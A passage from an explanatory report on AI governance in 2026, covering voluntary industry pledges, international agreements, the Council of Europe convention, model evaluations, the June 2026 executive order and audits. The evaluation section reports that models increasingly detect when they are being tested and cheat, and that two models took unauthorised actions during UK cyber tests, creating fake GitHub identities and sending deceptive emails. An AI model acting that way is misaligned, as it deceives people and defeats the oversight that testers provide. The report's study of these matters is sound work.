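3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and sees that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking followed the incidents that the companies had disclosed, including an intrusion into Hugging Face.

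These points describe an organisation in some detail but don't set a required level of safety. The internal team and the auditor both check whether the controls work "as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer could therefore pass with lax controls that worked as designed. The auditor's reports also go to the company's board, so the public can verify less than Wang and colleagues had recommended.

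The accord has no enforcement mechanism. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and, in remarks quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution". The accord lacks the courts that usually enforce a constitution. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also praised the companies for policing themselves and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee the effort.

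Signing may have required little change from the companies. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they had already adopted several of the practices. A pledge to continue existing work can still be useful if it makes stopping more awkward, but the work itself should not be counted as an effect of the pledge.

### What the December dates add

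The accord originally had no timetable. On December 3, nine weeks after the signing, the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the dates below. The commitments are reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
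| --- | --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size, and whether it can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor may see, and when the work must be finished |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls | How soon the controls must work |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | How high the minimum is |
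| January 31, 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether a company that tried and failed has broken its word |

A deadline makes a breach easier to see. Until December, a signatory without an auditor could keep saying it was looking for one. From January 1 it will be late, and it will look worse if the other five have met the deadline. The dates raise the chance of detection but add no sanction, so the expected penalty for a breach is still zero. The pressure to comply comes from embarrassment and from whatever else the government might do.

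The dates also make it much easier to check that something exists than that it works. A company can hire an auditor by a December 31 deadline but give the auditor little to examine. It can also move a deadline it has missed, as Anthropic did in 2024.

### The chemical industry's experience

Voluntary commitments in AI are too recent to show whether promises without penalties change conduct over many years. The chemical industry has a longer record with such promises. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, recounts that the industry's American trade association started the Responsible Care programme in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Basta, writing in the trade press, mentions the argument that the programme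 began as a way to avoid extensive regulation.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked by comparing the environmental performance of member companies with that of other chemical companies. They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to a public federal register. Supporters of self-regulation expected shared norms and peer pressure to make members cleaner, while critics expected some companies to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

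King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, and found evidence that they improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The comparison with non-members was essential because the whole industry was getting cleaner. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Anyone who looked only at members before and after they joined might have credited Responsible Care with progress that was happening anyway. The study of the White House commitments has no such comparison group.

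The finding applies only partly to AI. A little-known chemical company could go unnoticed in a large association, and when one plant had an accident, the public blamed the whole industry. Lenox describes the resulting temptation to free-ride, because a careless company benefits from the shared reputation while the others share the harm from its failures. The six signatories of the 2026 accord are famous and journalists follow each of them, so a careless one would be easier to notice. Some of the temptation remains, though, because a catastrophe at one developer would probably lead to regulation of all of them.

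Compliance is harder to measure in AI, however, than it was in the chemical industry. Chemical plants had a legal duty to report their emissions, so King and Lenox could measure what members did. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what companies chose to publish. Even reporters who watch a developer closely can be unable to tell whether its internal controls work.

Responsible Care later changed, and its defenders answered the study by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The 2026 accord calls for outside checks from the start, so it is stronger on paper than the programme King and Lenox studied, but it still lacks the explicit sanctions they found missing.

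### Drafts of later law

The best argument for pledges is that governments can get them quickly. In 2023, the first companies signed about two months after the White House first met with the chief executives. The 2026 accord took about a week, starting with a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner. Congress was at an impasse. Johnson said that earlier proposals from a House task force on AI were obsolete and that agreement was hard to reach, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

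A pledge can also show legislators whether a rule is workable before they impose it on everyone by statute. Wildeford points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations and regulators later built on them. If a pledged practice becomes common, it may help a court decide what counts as reasonable care.

There are signs that AI pledges are leading to laws. SB 53 now attaches duties to the same safety frameworks that the companies at Seoul promised. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks for national rules. According to the 2026 accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This doesn't prove that the pledges caused the laws, but legislators did have tested wording to work from.

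Wildeford also gives reasons for doubt. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, but there may not be that much time with AI, and early mistakes may do lasting harm. Competition rewards companies that cut corners, and a company can leave a pledge at any time. Google, for example, promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and removed the promise in 2025.

A pledge may also take the place of a law. Duball calls the 2026 accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continues to oppose. On the day he signed the accord, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development. If the accord becomes the basis of a statute, the companies that helped write the accord will have had an early say in their own regulation, which may make the law more workable but may also weaken it.

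### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? Only the companies that sign. Sixteen made the 2023 commitments, but only six signed the 2026 accord, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.
2. How exact is the duty? Fairly exact when it calls for a document, a team or an auditor by a certain date, and vague about how safe a model has to be.
3. Who can see a breach? Anyone can notice a missing framework. Whether internal controls work is visible mainly to staff and, under the 2026 accord, to the auditor and the board committee.
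4. Who can act, and with what? Nobody has a sanction under the pledge itself. A government can complain publicly, propose a law or turn to powers it holds for other reasons.
5. How fast? Companies can sign within days. No pledge sets a time limit for responding to a breach.
6. Who can change or review the rule? A signatory can withdraw on its own, and a new administration can lose interest. None of the pledges provides for an independent body to review either decision.

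## Agreements between governments

Governments also make promises to one another about AI. Developers are not parties to these agreements, so an agreement affects them only if a government turns it into law or policy at home.

A declaration states shared aims but creates no legal duty. A treaty creates legal duties only for states that ratify it (formally consent to be bound), and usually only once enough states have done so. Inspectors from an international body can check whether states comply, as those from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) do at nuclear sites. Governments have signed many declarations on AI, but the treaty closest to binding law has not entered into force, and no inspectorate for AI exists.

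| Instrument | Form | What a participating state must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summit declarations: Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026 | Declaration | Nothing that the law requires |
| G7 code of conduct, 2023 | Declaration | Nothing, because the code addresses AI developers |
| G20 AI Prosperity Compact, 2026 | Declaration | Invest in training workers "on a voluntary basis" |
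| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Closest to a declaration: a forum and an advisory body | Nothing, though it may attend and contribute |
| Network of national AI testing institutes | Declaration | Cooperate as far as it chooses |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Treaty, not yet in force | Once bound, have protective measures in place and report on them |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

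The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The declaration there had 28 signatories and focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk, an American outlet that covers government technology. Governments were a little more specific in Seoul six months later. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) quotes their plan to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The companies that made pledges at Seoul accepted a firmer duty because they promised to publish a document by a set date.

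The United States did not sign the declaration at the Paris summit in February 2025, where Vice President J.D. Vance tried to shift the focus from safety to opportunity. A year later it joined more than 80 countries, including China and Russia, in signing the New Delhi Declaration. Its seven "pillars" include AI for science and energy-efficient systems, and it stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration has roughly three times as many signatories as Bletchley's, but it commits them to less, which makes it easier to sign.

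The G20's agreement, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (US Commerce Department, 2026), is mostly about jobs. It does not mention model testing or dangerous capabilities.

The G7's code of conduct, from October 2023, deals more directly with frontier safety and has an accompanying reporting framework. But the code is addressed to companies, so a state can hardly break it, and the G7's interest seems to have faded. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the framework was updated in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention the G7 process in their texts from the Évian summit a month later.

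The United Nations has the widest membership. All 193 member states had a seat at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. A 40-member scientific panel presented its first report there, warning that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. But the panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought that would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

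In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group whose top priority for the process was capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first.

The network of testing institutes does more practical work. Ten countries and the European Union agreed in the Seoul Declaration to form it. Its members include the American and British institutes, which had already signed a memorandum with each other. In it, they said they intended to share information, exchange staff and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

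A memorandum of intentions doesn't give either country a right to the other's models. If the White House did ask OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers, as Reuters relayed, even the closest partnership in the network depends on one government's goodwill.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of European states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on September 5, 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and eight other non-European participants joined the negotiations, but China did not.

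The convention has 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. As of October 23, 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) had announced in May. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so four more signatories must ratify, including at least three member states. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. If the last required ratification came in December 2026, that date would be April 1, 2027.

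Even then, a state might not have to change much. The convention repeatedly requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures on matters such as transparency, accountability and privacy (Council of Europe, 2024). In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) confirms that existing measures can be enough and that even non-binding guidance may count. The convention is also not meant to create new human-rights obligations. A country with good laws on discrimination and data protection could perhaps ratify it without changing anything.

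Some duties are firmer. A state must consider whether certain uses of AI need a ban or moratorium, and it must give an independent domestic body the powers and resources to oversee compliance. But the state decides whether a ban is necessary and chooses the body.

The convention reaches companies only indirectly. It applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each state must "address" the risks and declare how it will do so. Norway said it would apply the convention's principles to private companies, and the EU said it would do this through its AI Act. Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". A state can change its declaration at any time.

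In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) compared the published drafts and found that negotiators had lowered the level of protection, partly through this indirect treatment of companies. An early study for the Council had favoured broad principles because detailed duties might be premature, more states would accept loose ones, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. That is true where courts define what the duties require, as American courts did with the Sherman Act, but the convention has no court of its own.

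The Council of Europe's AI convention also has large exemptions. States need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption" that applies regardless of what type of entity carries out the activities. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the convention's duties "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she questioned whether they could be enforced effectively.

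"Blanket" is slightly too strong, because the clause assumes that security work will still comply with international law, including human-rights law. But governments already have those duties, so the convention adds very little here.

The convention also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is less well known, but it may matter more for frontier developers because some of the most serious risks arise before release, when a thief might copy a model's weights or a model might get out of its test environment.

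The convention sets no penalties. Each state reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably. States that disagree about what the convention means must negotiate or use another peaceful method they both accept. Any party can leave with three to four months' notice.

The AI convention has one indirect route to a court, the European Court of Human Rights. That court often uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova thinks the AI convention's principles could guide it in the same way. The court's judgments bind European states, though, not American developers.

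### Why these agreements have so little force

Part of the explanation is that an international court can normally hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and none of the AI agreements in the table gives a court jurisdiction. A government that ignored its summit declaration would face only criticism from other governments.

AI commitments are also hard to check. A model is a file that a company can copy, and an outsider can't tell from a satellite photograph what a data centre is computing. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that arms control for AI will fail without a way to check commitments, just as nuclear disarmament would. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) is more optimistic, arguing that constraints on developing and deploying frontier models can be verified and independently audited. Both may be right,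 because a large training run is much easier to find than a copy of the finished model.

At the New Delhi summit, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios called for countries to firmly reject global governance of AI. He said that AI could not bring a brighter future "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The United States also signed the summit's declaration, which was consistent with this position because the declaration gave no authority to anyone.

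An agreement without the United States and China would miss most AI development. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15 percent.

The United States and China distrust each other and are building separate groups. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, has 24 signatories and a non-binding founding declaration. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the organization had no Western members and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments.

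Still, China and the United States have begun to talk about AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). An incident channel could be very useful in a crisis, but it can't compel either country, or any company, to do anything.

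### How shared words reach national law

The strongest argument for these agreements is that national legislators borrow from them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, for example. The drafters of the Council of Europe convention adopted that definition, partly to harmonise terms across countries, and Stoyanova notes that it also matches the one in the EU's AI Act. Companies can be fined under that Act, so wording from a non-binding recommendation now helps determine who is liable.

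Scientific reports seem to spread between governments in a similar way. Bengio led an international report on AI safety, and an interim version appeared at the Seoul summit. Tanner and colleagues record that California's incident-reporting rules in SB 53 draw on it. Participants in their discussion also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese law. Those participants spoke anonymously, and similar categories don't prove influence, but it would be notable if rival governments were using the same categories of risk.

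Common testing methods could have a larger effect. If the institutes agree on how to test a model's biological knowledge, for example, and each country writes that method into its own rules, the result is in effect an international standard. Belfield expects developers to welcome this because they would rather not give a dozen governments slightly different versions of the same information.

Governments have copied the idea of a computing threshold more widely than the specific figure. Belfield wrote in 2024 that several governments had set similar thresholds, around 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses that figure, but the EU presumes systemic risk from 10^25, a tenth as much. A model between the two thresholds could face the EU's strictest duties and none of SB 53's.

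### An inspectorate backed by chips

Belfield's proposal is the most developed plan for giving international rules more force. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set safety standards, check compliance and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, building on existing export controls, would bar countries from importing advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their system of frontier regulation.

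The plan relies on the large amount of equipment needed to train a frontier model. Belfield estimated that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

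The agency would grow in stages:

1. National institutes test new frontier models and compare results.
2. The network develops ways to share data and do joint research.
3. Governments use the summits to agree on common safeguards.
4. The agency compares what companies publish with the rules, and tries out remote monitoring.
5. Inspectors visit data centres.

To monitor chips remotely, an auditor could send a cryptographic challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with a secret training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Manufacturers would also register each advanced chip under a unique identity, so that random audits could later reveal whether any were missing. Inspections would make a breach more likely to be detected, and the chip agreement would add a penalty.

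Critics object that governments agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that testing will produce the evidence governments need. This has happened only in part. Governments planned in Seoul to identify risk thresholds, but less than two years later, in New Delhi, they were praising voluntary measures.

Another objection is that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield agrees that this is true of a finished model but not of the training run, which needs buildings, chips and electricity. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy, in Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), calls such an agency unlikely because the spread of the technology is hard to control. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

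Critics also say the IAEA has failed, but Belfield cites assessments that it has been very successful. Its members include 178 of the 193 UN member states.

The chip sanction works best against countries that import chips. It would do little against a country that can make its own, and it gives nobody leverage over the United States, whose export controls the plan depends on. The agency could probably discipline a middle-sized country with ambitions in AI, but it would need the consent of the United States and China, which are home to most frontier developers.

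On September 22, 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The week before, a candidate for UN Secretary-General had called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons (AFP, 2026, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*). Belfield thinks building such institutions may take years or decades.

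### The six answers

1. Whom does it bind, and by what act? Declarations bind nobody legally. The Council of Europe convention will bind states that ratify it, once it is in force. Developers feel either one only through national law.
2. How exact is the duty? Usually very loose. The convention is exact about reports and procedure but leaves the choice of measures to each state.
3. Who can see a breach? Other governments and the public can notice a missing report or law. Nobody has a right to inspect a developer under any of these agreements.
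4. Who can act, and with what? Other governments can criticise or negotiate. To do more, they need powers from elsewhere, such as control over trade.
5. How fast? Governments can agree a declaration for a single summit. The Council of Europe began studying a possible treaty in 2019, and it was still not in force in late 2026.
6. Who can change or review the rule? A state can abandon a declaration at any time and leave the convention within about four months. Amending the convention takes the acceptance of every party, and no court has the job of reviewing how states apply it.

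## Technical standards, model evaluations and audits

When a government or company promises that AI models will be safe, somebody has to define "safe" and check whether a particular model qualifies. A standard sets out what counts as adequate, an evaluation measures what a model does, and an audit checks whether a claim is true. For example, a standard might require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. In the evaluation, testers would ask the model hard questions and have biologists grade the answers. An auditor would later check the developer's claim that it had run the test properly and blocked the dangerous answers.

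### Who writes the standards

The best-known American document is the AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system could do harm), measure and manage. The framework is voluntary. NIST left each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so two developers could both follow the framework faithfully and make opposite decisions about the same model.

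ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is firmer because a company can hire a certification firm to confirm that it meets the requirements. These cover the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The certificate covers how the company manages its AI, so it doesn't show that any particular model passed a test for dangerous capabilities.

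In May 2023, the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the EU's AI Act. These bodies have no power over developers, but their delay helped postpone part of the Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the EU later pushed back the Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because companies had no finished standards to follow. Most of the standards work covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission relies for now on a code of practice.

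### Who tests the models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, are government bodies that do much of the public testing. Both were previously called AI Safety Institutes. Neither can order a developer to hand over a model or cancel a release. Among private evaluators, METR, a non-profit in California, is known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research, based in London, looks for signs that a model is deceiving the people who use or test it.

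Evaluators distinguish between what a model can do, what it tends to do and what someone can make it do. A model might be able to write malicious code, refuse when a user asks for it directly, and still produce it when the request is cleverly worded. A test that uses only ordinary requests would miss both the ability and the weakness.

Outside testers often work under severe limits. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that they sometimes get days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Several testers may share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, and larger tests have become very expensive.

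A cap on use matters because testing may not reveal rare failures. If a tester makes 300 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer and all fail, the true success rate could still be close to 1 percent. At a rate of exactly 1 percent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is far below. If users made ten million similar requests, a rate of just under 1 percent would still mean almost 100,000 dangerous answers. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01 percent, the tester would need about 30,000 failed attempts and no successes.

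Even 30,000 attempts would prove little if the model behaved differently in tests than in use. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and detect when someone is evaluating them. Testers then have to guess how such a model would behave outside the test.

### How a finding gains force

A technical finding is not binding by itself, but it can gain some force through publication, an agreement that gives testers access, a law that rewards compliance with a standard, or another authority that acts on the result.

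Testers usually get access to an unreleased model through an agreement with its developer. According to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers followed in May 2026. Such an agreement can set what testers may see and whom they may tell. It doesn't oblige the developer to delay a release if the results are bad, and the developer can decline to renew it.

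Letting outsiders examine a company's systems can change what the company does, even when it grants access voluntarily. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents after OpenAI had let outside researchers examine it, and OpenAI widened the monitoring's coverage. METR could not compel OpenAI to admit the researchers or act on their findings.

Publishing a finding gives it force because people outside the testing arrangement can react to it. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers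 share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the count is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour. But the disclosure gave the public evidence about the models and about the institute's own controls, which the institute then began to strengthen.

A government can also stop its own testers from publishing findings that would put pressure on developers. In June 2026, after reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it continue. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites CAISI's published work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI could test them without DeepSeek's agreement, but publication was almost the only way it could put pressure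 on a developer in China.

European law offers the clearest example of a standard with legal consequences. Under the AI Act, if a company follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has officially listed, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" has long applied to toys as well. A manufacturer that doesn't follow the European toy standard, EN 71, has to show by other means that its toys are safe. Following the standard is voluntary, but most companies will prefer it to persuading a regulator some other way.

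A test has the most force when an authority with its own powers relies on it. In 2026, for instance, CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards before the Commerce Department lifted export controls on the company's models. CAISI's work mattered to the department, which, unlike CAISI, could impose and lift the controls.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

The Trump administration tried to make testing before release more systematic with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order also deals with the defence of government computers and with criminals who use AI. For frontier models, it sets up this process:

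1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
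4. The government and the developer together select those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The label "covered frontier model" mainly identifies the models that the government will ask to see, and it doesn't ban or restrict anything. The tests for the label measure only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not receive it.

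An earlier draft asked for much more time. In May, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a voluntary framework in which developers would share models at least 90 days before public release. President Trump postponed signing an earlier version because he did not want to obstruct American leadership in AI, and the final order shortened the period after AI companies objected, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?*

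The change from 90 days to 30 could be more or less than a two-thirds cut, because the two periods are defined differently. The 90 days were a minimum, but the 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered one week would comply with the order. The 90 days ended with public release, whereas the 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. News reports often wrongly describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

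The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not have used the order to create one anyway, because it invokes no statute that would support such a requirement and the courts would quickly have blocked it. A standard clause at the end also states that the order gives no one an enforceable right against the government. Developers therefore have no duty to submit a model, but a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would need some other law to challenge the decision in court.

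### A framework the public cannot read

Officials finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. Only participating companies were to receive the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know.

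Much of what they do know comes from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters. Their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from August 4, gives some details that the order leaves out.

| Part of the review | What is known | What is not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks | How officials define either condition |
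| Cyber threshold | The NSA's director decides whether a model crosses it | The tests and the score that counts |
| Handling of the model | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | How far a developer's own work must stop |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who settles a disagreement |
| Trusted partners | The government and the developer select them | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |

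The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that most worry US officials. American companies with open models are unsure whether the exclusion helps them, because they face fewer hurdles but customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

Models that a company uses only internally are another gap. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, warns that the most capable models are undisclosed and available only to developers' staff. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release, so employees might use a model for months before a government tester saw it. The limits on employees' access would apply only during the review.

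### The case for secrecy and the case against

Even critics of the order accept that there is a good reason to classify the tests. Hickok (2026) acknowledges in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that if the government published them, hostile states could work out which attacks it can and cannot detect. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, also finds it understandable to withhold details that could help someone launch a cyberattack. Secrecy also protects the test, because a developer could train a model on published questions and raise its score without making it safer. Companies also have an interest in confidentiality because they are handing over valuable unreleased products.

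On September 9, 2026, a coalition of 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*). Its members ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In the letter, released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition's main arguments were that the public cannot hold officials to account for a process it cannot see, that sharing the framework with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needs to read it before writing a law on the same subject.

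The signatories concede that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. The argument about hostile states justifies hiding the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not which officials conduct the review, how a company becomes a trusted partner or what happens when officials and a developer disagree.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the government keeps the detailed tests classified but publishes a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Export controls on chips already set public thresholds for measures such as processor speed. A public threshold would be cruder than the NSA's tests and would catch some harmless models, but a small developer could plan for it.

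A column in Semafor suggests a less sinister explanation for the secrecy, which is that the government may not yet have a mature method to hide. If so, publication would be less dangerous but more embarrassing, and outside criticism would be more useful.

Few people outside the executive branch can check which explanation is right. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. In September, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for records. The government soon released 132 pages, but they disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

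The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, which leaves no outsider in a position to catch an error. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' money, but they depend heavily on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

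### Whether the review is really voluntary

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The think tank, which signed the coalition letter, cites OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June, two weeks after export controls took two Anthropic models offline. In July the administration reportedly approved a broad launch.

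OpenAI waited for permission and then received it, as it would under a licensing system, but the order allowed it to refuse without breaking any rule. Any pressure came from the export controls. Another developer that doubts the government would use export controls against it therefore has little legal reason to submit a model.

Reviews can also become harder to refuse as more companies accept them. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become expected standards of care. A developer that skipped the review might then have to explain to customers, investors or a court why it did less than its competitors. This process would take longer than an export-control order, but it would not depend on one administration's willingness to use a drastic power.

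### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a developer did what it claimed, but only for what the auditor examined. The six leading American companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, so they will soon have to decide how much those auditors examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord leaves a critical gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without those definitions, two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality.

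Scope determines how much a favourable report means. Suppose a developer claims that a filter screens every request for help with biological weapons. An auditor could confirm from the records that the filter was running, but it would take an evaluation to establish that it catches most dangerous requests. If the contract covered only the filter, the auditor might also not report on whether a thief could steal the model and remove the filter. Desai warns that customers can mistake narrow findings for approval of the whole system.

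Getting evidence is harder for an AI auditor than for a financial one. A financial auditor can check a company's cash by asking its bank. Almost all the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company that built it, and an auditor who sees only selected records can't know what is missing. Even if the auditor has full access, the findings go out of date when the developer retrains the model or changes its safeguards.

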